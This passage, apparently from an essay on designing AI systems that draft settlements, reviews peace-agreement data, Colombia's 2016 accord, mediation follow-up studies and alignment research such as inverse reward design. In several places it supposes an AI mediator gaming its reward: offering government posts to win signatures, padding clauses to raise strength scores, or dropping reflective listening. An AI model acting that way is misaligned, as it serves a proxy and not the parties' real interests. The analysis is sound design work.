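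The two studies may disagree partly because they measured implementation differently. Jarstad and Nilsson had one record for each agreement, while Ottmann and Vüllers tracked events over time. If a rebel leader joined the cabinet in March and the president dismissed him in October, a single record might show that the government kept its promise. If peace then collapsed, sharing office would look useless, whereas a record of each event would show that the sharing had ended first.

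Ottmann and Vüllers also found that power-sharing mostly happens early. Up to 60% of the implementation of political, economic and territorial promises took place in the first year, compared with about 45% for military promises. If political power-sharing does help, it may have to begin while both sides are still deciding whether to trust the agreement.

All these results are harder to interpret because of how parties choose their terms. Williams cites a later study by Hartzell and Hoddie, which found that societies with more distrust tend to produce agreements with more kinds of power-sharing. Those agreements have a higher risk of failure from the start, so power-sharing may look less helpful than it is. But this doesn't easily explain why territorial and military sharing do better than political sharing, unless negotiators use political sharing in especially difficult cases.

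Even the uncertain version of this result is a problem for a system that drafts settlements. If its developers reward it for getting agreements signed, it will probably learn to offer the parties government posts, whether or not those posts help the peace last.

### Stronger texts and harder wars

A developer might try to avoid this by rewarding drafts that resemble strong peace agreements. The simplest measure of strength is the number of provisions, but this gives a ceasefire the same weight as a promise to respect cultural freedoms. Williams instead estimates strength from how 28 provisions appear together in the Uppsala data, with some further information from PA-X and the Matrix.

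The method comes from educational testing, where stronger students are more likely to answer hard questions correctly. Here, stronger agreements are more likely to contain "difficult" provisions. If agreement $i$ has strength $\theta_i$, the chance that it contains provision $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\theta_i - \alpha_j)}}.$$

The difficulty, $\alpha_j$, is the strength at which an agreement has a 50% chance of containing the provision. The other number, $\gamma_j$, measures how sharply the provision separates weak agreements from strong ones. For ceasefires, Williams estimates a difficulty of 0.09 and a $\gamma_j$ of 1.1, so an agreement with a strength of 0.09 has a 50% chance of containing a ceasefire, and one with a strength of 1.09 has a 75% chance. Regional autonomy and votes on independence are among the more difficult provisions.

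Some of the ten strongest texts did not hold. The Lusaka Protocol ended in full-scale war in Angola. Sierra Leone's rebels took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage the year after the 1999 Lomé agreement, and heavy fighting broke out in South Sudan's capital within a year of its 2015 agreement. The ten do not include the Good Friday Agreement or the Lancaster House Agreement, which ended the war in Rhodesia and is the second-longest-lasting agreement in the data.

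Williams found no statistically significant link between an agreement's strength and how long it lasted. Among the agreements that failed, stronger ones tended to fail sooner, with a correlation of −0.24. One likely reason is that difficult conflicts produce stronger texts. On a scale from about −2 to 3, agreements in ethnic conflicts scored 0.57 points higher than others, and those in wars with foreign involvement scored 0.36 points higher. If negotiators add more safeguards when the danger is greater, the safeguards can help even though they appear in agreements that collapse.

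In 30 agreements that the Matrix covers, each extra point of strength was associated with an implementation rate about 13 percentage points higher, so strong texts do not seem to fail because they are too ambitious to carry out. Williams warns that results from so few cases should be read critically.

The measure also assumes that adding a provision never weakens an agreement. This simplifies the mathematics, but a clause can provoke a group that would otherwise have stayed quiet, or promise money that a poor government doesn't have. The data can't show whether a warring party demanded a provision or a mediator suggested it, and Williams expects the provisions that parties demanded to matter much more. A system rewarded for a high strength score could raise it by adding clauses that neither side wanted.

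Other research links the text of an agreement more closely to how long peace lasts. Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 and found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as buffer zones, monitoring and clear rules about what counted as a violation. Kane also cites studies in which civil war agreements lasted longer if they covered more policy areas, but warns against making them so detailed that the parties can't adapt.

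Fontana and colleagues used their own data to repeat an influential analysis by Hartzell and Hoddie and found that commissions, which earlier datasets had overlooked, were important in the long term. This fits Cuhadar and Druckman's result for inclusive commissions. If the parties discover after signing that the agreement missed something, they can take the dispute to a commission.

### Colombia after ten years

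Colombia's 2016 agreement with the FARC, which Congress approved after voters had rejected an earlier version, is the most closely monitored peace agreement. The accord gives the Kroc Institute the main responsibility for tracking implementation, according to ThinkND's *Launch of the Kroc Institute’s Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation*. Kroc's researchers divided the text into 578 commitments and score each one from 0 to 3 every month.

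Progress on Colombia's peace accord was fast in the first year and then slowed. About four-fifths of the commitments the parties completed that year involved setting up monitoring bodies or commissions, appointing people, passing laws or taking procedural steps. The news agency Prensa Latina reported that 30% of the accord was complete by November 2021, up only two percentage points in a year. MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años con un 36%* (2026) put the figure at 36% on the tenth anniversary in November 2026.

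The percentage is low partly because of how people count. The figures below are Kroc's for the end of the seventh year, published by the campaign group IRTF Cleveland.

| State of the commitment | Score | Share of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | 0 | 10% |
| Minimal | 1 | 39% |
| Intermediate | 2 | 19% |
| Complete | 3 | 32% |

Colombia had completed 32% of the accord. The Matrix's formula, which gives credit for partial progress, produces a rate of 58% from the same figures. Neither number is wrong, but comparing Colombia's completion figure with another country's aggregate rate would make Colombia's progress look much worse than it is.

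Some of the most important parts of the accord are unfinished. It promised three million hectares for landless farmers within 12 years. Colombia's comptroller, who audits public spending, says this would take about 400 years at the present pace, MercoPress reports. The UN Verification Mission in Colombia warned in 2026 that the areas with the largest gaps in implementation are the ones that still have acute problems. Poor implementation may be prolonging the violence there, but violence also slows implementation by keeping surveyors and officials away.

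The parties carried out the promises that ended their own war. More than 13,600 fighters gave up their weapons, and in 2017 Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades. More than 11,000 former fighters are still active in the programme that helps them return to civilian life. But 521 people who signed up to the accord have since been killed, and the state never took control of the territory the FARC left. Other armed groups, including former FARC members who rejected the accord, are still fighting.

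The FARC, like the EPL after its earlier peace with the government, has not gone back to war as an organisation. But a farmer in an area that another armed group now controls might reasonably say that there is no peace.

International support seems to have helped. Madhav Joshi, whose study Stowe describes, followed all 578 commitments from December 2016 to April 2023 and found that those with more support from foreign governments and organisations made more progress. Joshi argues that such partners bring money and expertise, and make it embarrassing for leaders to abandon a promise. Even President Duque, who had campaigned against the accord, did not abandon it. But partners may have chosen commitments that were already likely to succeed, which would make their effect look larger than it was.

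Embarrassment works less well on a government that is proud to oppose the agreement. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, calls the agreement a false peace. MercoPress reports that he has cut the budget of the court that tries former guerrillas and soldiers, and has ended talks with other armed groups. Former president Santos replies that the trouble comes from the failure to carry out the agreement.

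Even a perfect score would not prove that the accord had served people's interests. The accord promised a unit to search for people who had disappeared during the war. Kroc's researchers gave that commitment full marks in September 2018, when the unit had a director, a budget, staff, an office, a plan and open cases. The score was a fair measure of whether the government had set up the unit, but the families wanted to know what had happened to their relatives, and most of that work still lay ahead.

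Researchers could check such outcomes separately, by counting the people found or asking families whether they had received an answer. The UN mission will soon stop monitoring rural reform, at the government's request and with American support, although it is one of the parts of the accord that have advanced least.

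## What follow-up studies of mediation found

Researchers who study disputes over unpaid bills or between neighbours can phone both sides a few months later and ask how the agreement is working, which is hard to do after a civil war. The samples are often small and the mediators were all human, but these studies are a better guide than the peace data to what happens after an ordinary settlement.

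### Good terms and later success

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 community mediation sessions in New York State. Each case had one session of about 75 minutes. The researchers interviewed the complainant and the respondent (the person complained about) immediately afterwards and again four to eight months later.

According to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, 63 of the 73 cases ended in agreement. At the later interview, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents said the other side had complied, and 76% said no new problems had come up. Equal numbers described the relationship as pleasant and as unpleasant. The success rate was therefore 86% if measured by agreements but only about 60% if measured by reported compliance.

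Pruitt and colleagues also scored each agreement on how well it solved the immediate problems. These scores were unrelated to later compliance, improved relations or the absence of new problems. Clear and feasible terms did not predict success either. Success was more closely related to what happened during the session. Complainants were more likely to say later that the relationship had improved if the two sides had worked on the problem together. They also reported better results on all three measures if respondents felt that the mediation had been fair and that all the problems had come out.

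The result about respondents is more persuasive because one person judged the session and another judged what followed, so one person's general cheerfulness could not have produced both answers.

Better agreements did not hold up better in these studies, which suggests that whether a settlement lasts depends on more than how well its terms meet the parties' interests. Perhaps people keep promises that they helped to make, or perhaps working out one problem together teaches them how to handle the next. These findings would not have greatly surprised Fisher and Ury, who advised negotiators to solve problems jointly. But if a drafter followed only their advice about interests and gave an excellent text to two people who had barely spoken, the settlement might not last.

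The study is weaker evidence against the importance of good terms than it first appears. The researchers scored how well each agreement dealt with the problems the parties had brought to the session, which is closer to their stated terms ($s_i$) than to their interests ($u_i$). An agreement could settle an argument about a barking dog without addressing why the neighbours disliked each other. The parties had also accepted all 63 agreements. If they had turned down the worst proposals, the rest may have been too similar for differences in quality to show.

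Imprecise measurement could hide a real effect too. Let $\rho_q$ and $\rho_s$ be the reliability of the scores for quality and later success, where 1 means no random error. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_q\,\rho_s}.$$

If the true correlation were .4 and both measures had a reliability of .6, the expected observed correlation would be .24. With 63 agreements, a correlation must reach about .25 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would miss this respectable effect about half the time.

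Joint problem solving may also partly be a sign of an easy case. *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992), which also analysed 73 hearings in New York State, found more joint problem solving between people with a continuing relationship and less where the conflict had already escalated. People who can work together in a hearing might have got on better afterwards whatever the mediator did.

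### Paying what they agreed to pay

Small claims courts offer a firmer measure of success, which is whether the defendant pays. In *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (1984), McEwen and Maiman studied disputes over up to $800 in six Maine courts. They interviewed people four to eight weeks after the hearing. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they called again 6 to 18 months after the case ended. The table covers the 316 cases in which the defendant owed something.

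| How the case ended | Cases | Complied fully | Complied partly | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Settlement negotiated without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judge's decision after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judge's decision without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

Nobody assigned the cases at random, so cooperative people might have been more likely to choose mediation. But judges often sent people to mediation without asking them, and defendants in those cases complied fully almost as often (78.0%) as when the parties had chosen it (82.2%).

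The terms also differed. Mediated settlements averaged 55% of the plaintiff's claim, compared with 80% for judges' awards, and a smaller sum is easier to pay. In 35% of settlements, mediated or not, the defendant paid immediately, which leaves little opportunity to break the agreement. Only 9% of judgments included immediate payment. In 14 cases the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool, and all 14 defendants complied fully.

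The terms of a settlement mattered in Maine. Defendants who had settled were about 24 percentage points more likely to pay at least something than those who had lost before a judge. After McEwen and Maiman allowed for the terms, the defendant's income and other factors, the gap for a typical case was about 11 points. They attribute much of the remaining gap to consent, arguing that people who could have refused a settlement feel more responsible for what they accepted. However, consent made no clear difference to whether defendants who started paying went on to pay in full.

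Of the defendants who had settled, 28% called the result unfair, but three-quarters of that group complied fully. People accepted terms they considered unfair for various reasons. One plaintiff was "worn down", and one defendant had a plane to catch. All of these settlements would count as successes if judged by acceptance, and many would if judged by compliance.

McEwen and Maiman suggest judging whether consent is real by how often people turn proposals down. In Maine, about 35% of mediations ended without an agreement. By that standard, the designer of an AI mediator should be suspicious if nearly everyone accepts its drafts.

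*Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995) found a much smaller difference in four courts around Boston. Six to twelve weeks after the court date, 62% of defendants in mediated cases had paid in full, compared with 60% of those who had gone straight to trial. The share who had paid nothing was 18% after mediation and 31% after trial, but the overall difference could have been due to chance. People thought mediation was a fairer process than a trial, yet defendants who thought so were not clearly more likely to pay. Defendants paid a larger share when they owed less.

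The two studies may disagree because Wissler called sooner and reached far fewer of the people who had gone to trial. In the two courts that asked for consent by post, only 16% of the people who had gone to trial completed an interview, compared with 60% of those who had settled in mediation. Neil Vidmar had argued that mediation looks effective because defendants who admit owing part of the money are more willing both to settle and to pay. Wissler found no link between admitting part of a debt and paying it, so that explanation doesn't seem to account for the Boston results.

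A review by the Department of Justice Canada, *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, combined five estimates and found that mediation had a modest positive effect on how fully people thought the other side had complied. Only one of the five came from a study with random assignment. The review had just one estimate for long-term satisfaction.

### Twelve years after a custody dispute

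Resolution Systems Institute's *Family* describes a New Jersey programme that mediated the financial side of divorce. Over two years, 75 cases that settled in mediation led to 34 further court motions, and 75 that did not settle led to 104. Mediation may not explain the difference, because couples who can agree about money may have less to fight about.

In *Child custody mediation and litigation*, Emery and colleagues (2001) followed families from a trial that randomly assigned parents to try mediation over custody or take the usual legal route, so parents did not choose their own group. Twelve years later, the researchers obtained information from 52 parents in the mediation group and 48 in the other.

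| After 12 years | Mediation | Usual legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Non-resident parent saw the children at least once a week | 30% | 9% |
| Non-resident parent saw them once or not at all in the past year | 15% | 39% |
| Average number of changes to the original arrangement | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The percentages in the first row probably represent about eight families against two, so their exact size is uncertain. Non-resident parents in the mediation group also had more say in bringing up the children, without more conflict between the parents. The mental health of parents and children did not differ between the two groups.

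Parents who mediated changed their arrangements more than four times as often. Emery and colleagues read most of the changes as signs of cooperation and flexibility, which makes sense, because a schedule that suits a child of four is unlikely to suit that child at fourteen. A researcher who defined success as keeping to the original terms would have scored mediation as the worse method. When the parties will have to deal with each other for years, an agreement may serve them best if they can change it without another fight.

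Satisfaction fell over the years among both parents who had mediated and those who had not, especially among fathers. Fathers who had mediated remained much more satisfied than fathers who had not, while mothers in the two groups differed little. A questionnaire on the day of the agreement could not have measured the decline.

This trial has the strongest design of the follow-up studies, but it tested mediation as a whole. The mediators combined problem solving with something closer to therapy, and the trial can't show how much the parents benefited from talking to each other, from better terms or from avoiding a court battle.

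### Which mediator behaviours helped

Lorig Charkoudian, the head of a Maryland mediation organisation, tried to separate the effects of different mediator behaviours in two studies for the state's courts. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) covered small claims and similar cases, and *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) covered custody disputes. Trained observers watched the sessions and recorded what mediators did. Researchers surveyed people before and after the session, called them about four months later in the small claims study and seven months later in the custody study, and checked court records after a year.

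| What the mediator did more of | Small claims: agreement | Small claims: later | Custody: agreement | Custody: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the parties for solutions | More likely | Fewer returns to court for enforcement | More likely | No clear effect |
| Reflected back feelings and interests | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less likely | Parents better able to work together |
| Offered opinions and solutions | No clear effect | Parties less happy with the outcome | No clear effect | No clear effect |
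| Met the parties separately | No clear effect | More returns to court for enforcement | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The custody results are the most troubling for a developer who rewards a system for reaching agreements. Reflecting, which means repeating back what parents have expressed, made agreement less likely, but it was the only set of behaviours linked to lasting improvements in how parents dealt with each other. Such a system would learn to stop reflecting. It would keep asking for solutions, which raised the agreement rate but had no detectable effect months later in custody cases. Mediators who both reflected and asked for solutions could still expect more agreements than those who did neither.

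In both studies, reaching an agreement made people more positive that day but had no clear effect on any of the attitudes or experiences they reported in the later interview.

In custody cases, time in separate meetings improved parents' opinion of the mediator but lowered their confidence that they could work with each other. That result depends on only a few cases, since the average mediator spent about 2% of the session in separate meetings. The small claims mediators spent about 10% of their time in them.

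The mediators chose how to behave, so difficult disputes may have led them to hold separate meetings, rather than the meetings making the disputes more difficult. Charkoudian tried to allow for this by measuring how hostile and prepared people were beforehand, but such corrections are unreliable with few cases, and the small claims study's analysis of returns to court used 21 factors to explain 97 cases. Researchers also reached fewer than half of the participants for the follow-up, 114 of 269 in the small claims study and 117 of 270 in the custody study.

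People rated their own compliance higher than the other side's. On a scale from one to five, parents rated their own follow-through at 4.73 and the other parent's at 3.36. In small claims cases, parties rated themselves at 4.59 and the other side at 3.67. Self-reports alone are therefore weak evidence of compliance, since a researcher who asked people only about their own conduct would conclude that almost everyone keeps their agreements.

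### What negotiators value besides the terms

The Subjective Value Inventory gives researchers a more systematic way to ask how a negotiation went. Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published it in 2006, after asking people what they cared about when they negotiated and sorting the answers. It has 16 questions, four on each of four subjects, answered on a seven-point scale.

| Part | What the questions are about |
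|---|---|
| The outcome | Whether the person is satisfied with the terms and thinks they are legitimate |
| The self | Whether the person lost face or acted against their own principles |
| The process | Whether the other side listened and the procedure felt fair |
| The relationship | Whether the person trusts the other side and expects to deal with them well in future |

Even the first part measures feelings about the terms, which may differ from what the terms are worth. A seller can be delighted with a price well below what the buyer would have paid.

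Curhan and colleagues later surveyed MBA graduates who had negotiated job offers. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the deal had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes. In another study, students negotiated twice with the same partner. Pairs who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, even after the researchers allowed for how well they had done in the first.

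These results fit Pruitt and colleagues' finding that the session mattered more than the terms. They have a similar weakness, because cheerful people may enjoy both their negotiations and their jobs. Being content with a job is also different from keeping a promise that has become burdensome. *Is procedural justice enough?* argues that the feeling of fairness is fairly transient, whereas relationships endure, and that arbitration may sometimes be better than mediation for an ongoing relationship.

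The inventory would still be better than asking parties whether they accept a draft, or than using the single satisfaction score in the AgentMediation simulations. But if developers trained models on it, the inventory would become another proxy, like the shoppers' immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' study.

### Settlements that the parties did little to write

None of these researchers tested a machine-drafted settlement. The closest human equivalent is a mediator who proposes solutions. In Charkoudian's small claims study, people whose mediators did this more were later less satisfied and less likely to say that the outcome was working. Hale and Gratch counted their AI mediator's frequent trade-off suggestions as a strength, and they may be one when neither side can see a good trade. Charkoudian recorded whether mediators offered solutions but not how good the solutions were, and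 in custody cases offering them did no detectable harm.

The Habermas Machine and Bergen and Kraus's system also work with each person in private. The results on separate meetings are a reason to worry about a system that never brings the parties together, but less of a reason to worry about one that prepares them to meet.

Participation alone does not guarantee compliance. The people in Maine who negotiated without a mediator had the most control over their terms, yet fewer than half of the defendants complied fully, partly because few of those defendants were businesses, which usually pay. But among individual defendants, the rate of full compliance was 40% after unassisted negotiation, compared with 73% after mediation and 36% after a trial without mediation. The mediators may have helped by writing the terms down, arranging a payment on the spot or witnessing the promise. Software can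 easily do the first two, but nobody has shown whether people feel as bound by a promise made in front of a program as by one made in front of a person.

The harm from leaving the parties out of the drafting probably depends on what the settlement requires of them later. A refund that arrives the same afternoon needs no goodwill. But parents who share a child will have to revise their arrangements repeatedly, and they get no practice at this if a program gives them a finished schedule. That is a good reason to involve them in the drafting, even if the program could write a better first version alone.

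Involvement can also mean little, as community groups in Colombia's rural development programme found. Wissler warns that people may be satisfied with a process that lets them tell their story even when the result is unjust.

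## How to specify a system that serves interests

A designer can start by making the parties' acceptance a requirement, because a settlement can't bind people who have refused it. Once the parties would accept a draft, the system gets no more reward for making it easier to accept.

Economists give similar advice about employees whose work is only partly measurable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, describes two of their examples. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. A garage that pays mechanics per repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. A mediator rewarded for signatures has much the same incentive as the mechanic.

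The designer then needs something to put in place of that reward. A system could work through these steps:

1. Ask each party what its demands are for.
2. Keep several hypotheses about each party's interests, with a probability for each.
3. Write options that differ in substance as well as wording.
4. Drop any option that a party couldn't carry out or would later gain by breaking.
5. Explain what each remaining option would give and cost the parties.
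6. Let the parties choose an option, change one or refuse them all.

Bergen and Kraus's system attempts the first two steps and the Habermas Machine attempts part of the third, but neither goes through all six.

The last step depends on the parties' own consent, which may not match the thresholds they first stated. A system that discarded every draft below a stated threshold would have discarded the Sinai treaty. If a promising draft fails one of a party's tests, the system should ask that party whether the test still matters.

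### Asking what a demand is for

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. One mediator, called Caleb in the study, gave the example of someone who insists on turning the temperature down. The emotion behind the demand might come from the death of an uncle from pneumonia three years earlier. The person wouldn't list that death among their demands, and a mediator who only negotiated the temperature would never learn about it.

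A system needs rules for asking good questions. In Bergen and Kraus's system, the critic rejects any message that contains more than one question, offers only praise or accepts a vague answer. The module that infers preferences gives each guess a confidence score, and its guesses became more accurate as the conversation went on.

When issues are raised also matters. *Deal Points and When to Address Them* (2026), an article by a practising mediator, reports that parties often resist "getting into the weeds" until they are very close to a deal, and that forcing them can backfire. But it recommends that everyone know about potentially deal-breaking issues during the negotiations. For States A and B, that would mean discussing troops in the hills early and leaving the upkeep of boundary markers until later.

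The system should also ask important questions more than once. Many sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment changed their priorities during the dispute. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that a system that treats early preferences as fixed goals may protect the positions that mediation is supposed to change.

### A list of demands as evidence

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what each outcome is worth, so the robot gains by finding out.

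In one of their examples, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person did that here, the robot would conclude that the person wants paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.04 at first but increases the value of what the robot makes by 3.2.

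A party can teach a mediator in a similar way, for example by volunteering which demand it would give up first. But such teaching works because the person and the robot want the same thing. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people, each can gain by exaggerating. They cite a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that no acceptable general procedure removes this temptation, because any procedure that does must leave the choice to one person, consider only two outcomes, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds.

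Their remedy is to learn from choices that have consequences for the person making them. In their analysis of a vote with three voters and three options, a voter has a reason to misreport more than a third of the possible preferences. That share falls to a ninth if voters also have to live with the option they voted for and care about this as much as the result. A mediator dividing Ana and Ben's business could let each of them run the part they claim to want for a month. Bluffing would then be unpleasant, though the test would take a month.

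Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to written objectives. They treat an objective as evidence of what its author wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the author had in mind. Let $s$ be a party's list, $u$ one hypothesis about its interests, and $x_s$ the draft that following the list would have produced in those situations. The probability that the party would write this list is then roughly

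$$P(s \mid u) \propto e^{\beta u(x_s)},$$

where $\beta$ is higher for people who write their lists carefully.

Suppose A wrote its list before anyone proposed putting B's troops in the hills. The villages were safe in every draft A had in mind, so A would have written the same list whether or not it cared about them. Their omission is therefore no evidence that A doesn't care.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that crossed a map to reach a target. Its designer had thought about grass and dirt but not lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. The robot often drove into the lava when it took the designer's objective literally, but mostly avoided it when it treated the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted and planned for the worst plausible interpretation.

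Both robots did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the familiar types of terrain. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot also had to reason from the labels, which made it harder to infer what the designer might have wanted and how uncertain to be about it. An AI mediator that sorts everything a party says into a preset list of issues could have similar problems.

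### What one more question is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that A's list is incomplete. If the list is complete, draft X is worth its stated score of 80 to A, and draft Y is worth 65. If A has left out the villages, X is worth 40 and Y is worth 70. No deal is worth 50 in either case. The expected values for A are

$$E[u_A(X)] = 80 - 40p \quad\text{and}\quad E[u_A(Y)] = 65 + 5p,$$

so Y is better on average once $p$ exceeds one third.

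A mediator that looked only at the average would recommend X when $p$ is 30%, although A would then have a 30% chance of ending up worse off than with no deal. A designer can add a limit on that risk:

$$P\bigl(u_i(x) < d_i\bigr) \le 0.1 \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

This limit rules out X once $p$ exceeds 10% and always allows Y. But when $p$ is 20%, A gets an average of 6 fewer points from Y than from X.

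The mediator can avoid most of this trade-off by asking one more question. Suppose it asks whether anything A cares about lies below the hills, and the answer shows for certain whether the list is complete. The mediator can then offer X if it is and Y if it isn't, which is worth $80 - 10p$ to A on average.

| Chance that the list is incomplete | X | Y | Ask, then choose | Gain from asking, no risk limit | Gain from asking, 10% risk limit |
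|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.0 | 65.3 | 79.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 76.0 | 65.5 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 72.0 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 33% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

With the limit in place, the question is worth most when $p$ is just above 10%, because a reassuring answer makes X available again.

The answer may be wrong. Suppose $p$ is one third and, when the villages matter, A remembers them only 80% of the time. If A mentions nothing, the chance that its list is incomplete falls to about 9%, just low enough for X to pass. The question is then worth 8 points instead of 10, which is still a lot for a conversation that takes a minute.

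B's interests strengthen the case for Y, which is worth 13 points more to B than X. If the mediator adds the two states' scores, Y has the higher total once $p$ exceeds about 4%. But A might reasonably object to giving up its favourite draft for B's benefit, and the arithmetic doesn't show that a point for A equals a point for B. A mediator could avoid comparing A's points with B's by showing the parties every draft that passes its checks, except those that score lower for both sides than another draft.

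Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot consider only the worst case, which is a stricter rule than the 10% limit. A mediator that followed it would choose Y even if $p$ were 1%. They concede that such a robot also avoids good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. A worst-case rule also needs a baseline to compare each option with. The no-deal value is the natural choice in a dispute, but if the estimate of it were as poor as the zero in the jersey experiment, almost any settlement would pass.

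The mediator also needs a sensible figure for $p$. Asking a language model to state its confidence is a poor method, judging by Cui and Lin's results with the large model. A developer could instead count how often, in past disputes of the same kind, a party raised an important new issue after drafting had begun. This count would miss problems that nobody ever noticed, so the mediator should keep some probability for "something else" and ask at least one open question that doesn't mention hills or villages.

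### When interests are not fixed numbers

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons not to let this calculation determine the final choice. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence of what matters to someone but a poor target for a machine to optimize. The paper accepts single scores for narrow decisions, such as planning a trip, in which people readily weigh comfort against cost. A refund dispute may be similar, but a choice between customs revenue and villagers' lives probably isn't.

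A party may be unable to rank two drafts. Suppose A's cabinet can't decide between X and Y, and the mediator adds a little revenue to X. If the cabinet had valued the drafts equally, the extra revenue should make it choose X. If it still can't decide, no pair of numbers represents its view of the drafts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help people understand a choice like this without pretending to know the answer.

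A system could aim for the preferences that a party would have if it were better informed. That would deal with the forgotten villages, but it may not correct for the way people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive ones. After years with a bullying business partner, someone may ask for very little, and learning more facts may not change that.

Even if the numbers are not exactly right, a designer can still use them to decide when to ask another question or warn a party about a risk.

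### Writing options that can survive a mistake

An agreement will have gaps no matter how many questions a mediator asks. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives several reasons: people have limited foresight, some promises are too expensive to prove in court, and a party may avoid mentioning a problem because doing so would reveal something damaging. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

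In ordinary life, law and custom fill many of these gaps. Someone hired to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even though the contract never mentions it, because breaking it could mean paying for it or losing the job. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes has no such incentive to avoid the vase. A mediator could likewise use laws and customs to suggest terms that the parties forgot, such as who pays for repairs to a shared fence. It should show them these terms instead of assuming that they agree.

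Mediators have several devices for finding gaps or limiting the damage they cause, and each has a cost.

The simplest way to find out the parties' interests is to have everyone criticise one draft. At Camp David, the Americans kept revising a text instead of asking Egypt and Israel to exchange proposals. The *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian records multiple annotated drafts of the two framework documents. One draft, published by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Camp David Negotiations*, has bracketed changes throughout, including one requiring both nations' consent before United Nations forces could leave Sharm el-Sheikh. Criticism can reveal interests that a party never thought to list, because it is often easier to object to a clause than to describe an ideal agreement.

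Whoever drafts a settlement has a good deal of power, because a party that wants to restore a missing clause has to persuade the drafter. According to *“Getting Control” at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, Carter insisted on keeping control of the single negotiating text. An AI system that drafts a settlement should record every change and the reason for it.

A mediator can also offer several packages at once. *Post settlement settlement*, an advice page from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, notes that this lets negotiators make offers without showing which one they prefer. The mediator can also use the packages to test whether a party has listed everything that matters to it. Suppose two drafts both score 70 on A's stated terms but put B's troops in different places. If A strongly prefers one, something important is missing from its list. However, the parties have to read more text, and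 they may choose strategically if they think the other side will learn their answer.

The packages must differ in substance. Peter Carnevale of the University of Southern California sorts agreements into eight types, including one in which the parties replace their original interests with new ones. The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* reports that GPT-4o classified examples much as human judges did, though recognising an unusual agreement is easier than inventing one. A designer could require drafts of several types so that the system doesn't write 16 versions of the same compromise.

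Contingent terms specify what will happen under different conditions, which helps when the parties disagree about the future. A divorcing couple might keep their house for now and agree on rules for selling it or buying each other out years later. Ivy, another mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, said that writing such agreements could take as long as seven hours and was like drawing a flowchart. Five yes-or-no conditions can produce 32 combinations. Software could do much of this work easily, but people would still have to understand the result. Parties may also be tempted to manipulate the conditions. If an agreement lets B's troops enter the hills after an attack, B has a reason to exaggerate one.

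Verification makes cheating harder to hide, but somebody has to pay the inspectors, and each side must let outsiders see things it would rather keep secret. If nobody can check a promise at a reasonable cost, the drafter should look for one that is easier to check. For example, a ban on tanks in the hills is easier to check than a promise that the troops there have no hostile purpose.

A review clause sets a date for the parties to reconsider the terms. It is useful when they expect to learn something important later, such as how an arrangement affects a growing child. But it can lead to hold-up, where a party demands something in return for agreeing to a sensible change. The existing agreement matters a great deal because it remains in force if the review fails. Draft X with a review after two years would leave B's troops above the villages while the two states argued. A safer version would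 keep the troops out unless both states agreed to let them in.

If parties postpone a question without a workable default, they may never answer it, as with the Camp David plan for the Palestinians, which Quandt (2016) calls "a dead letter".

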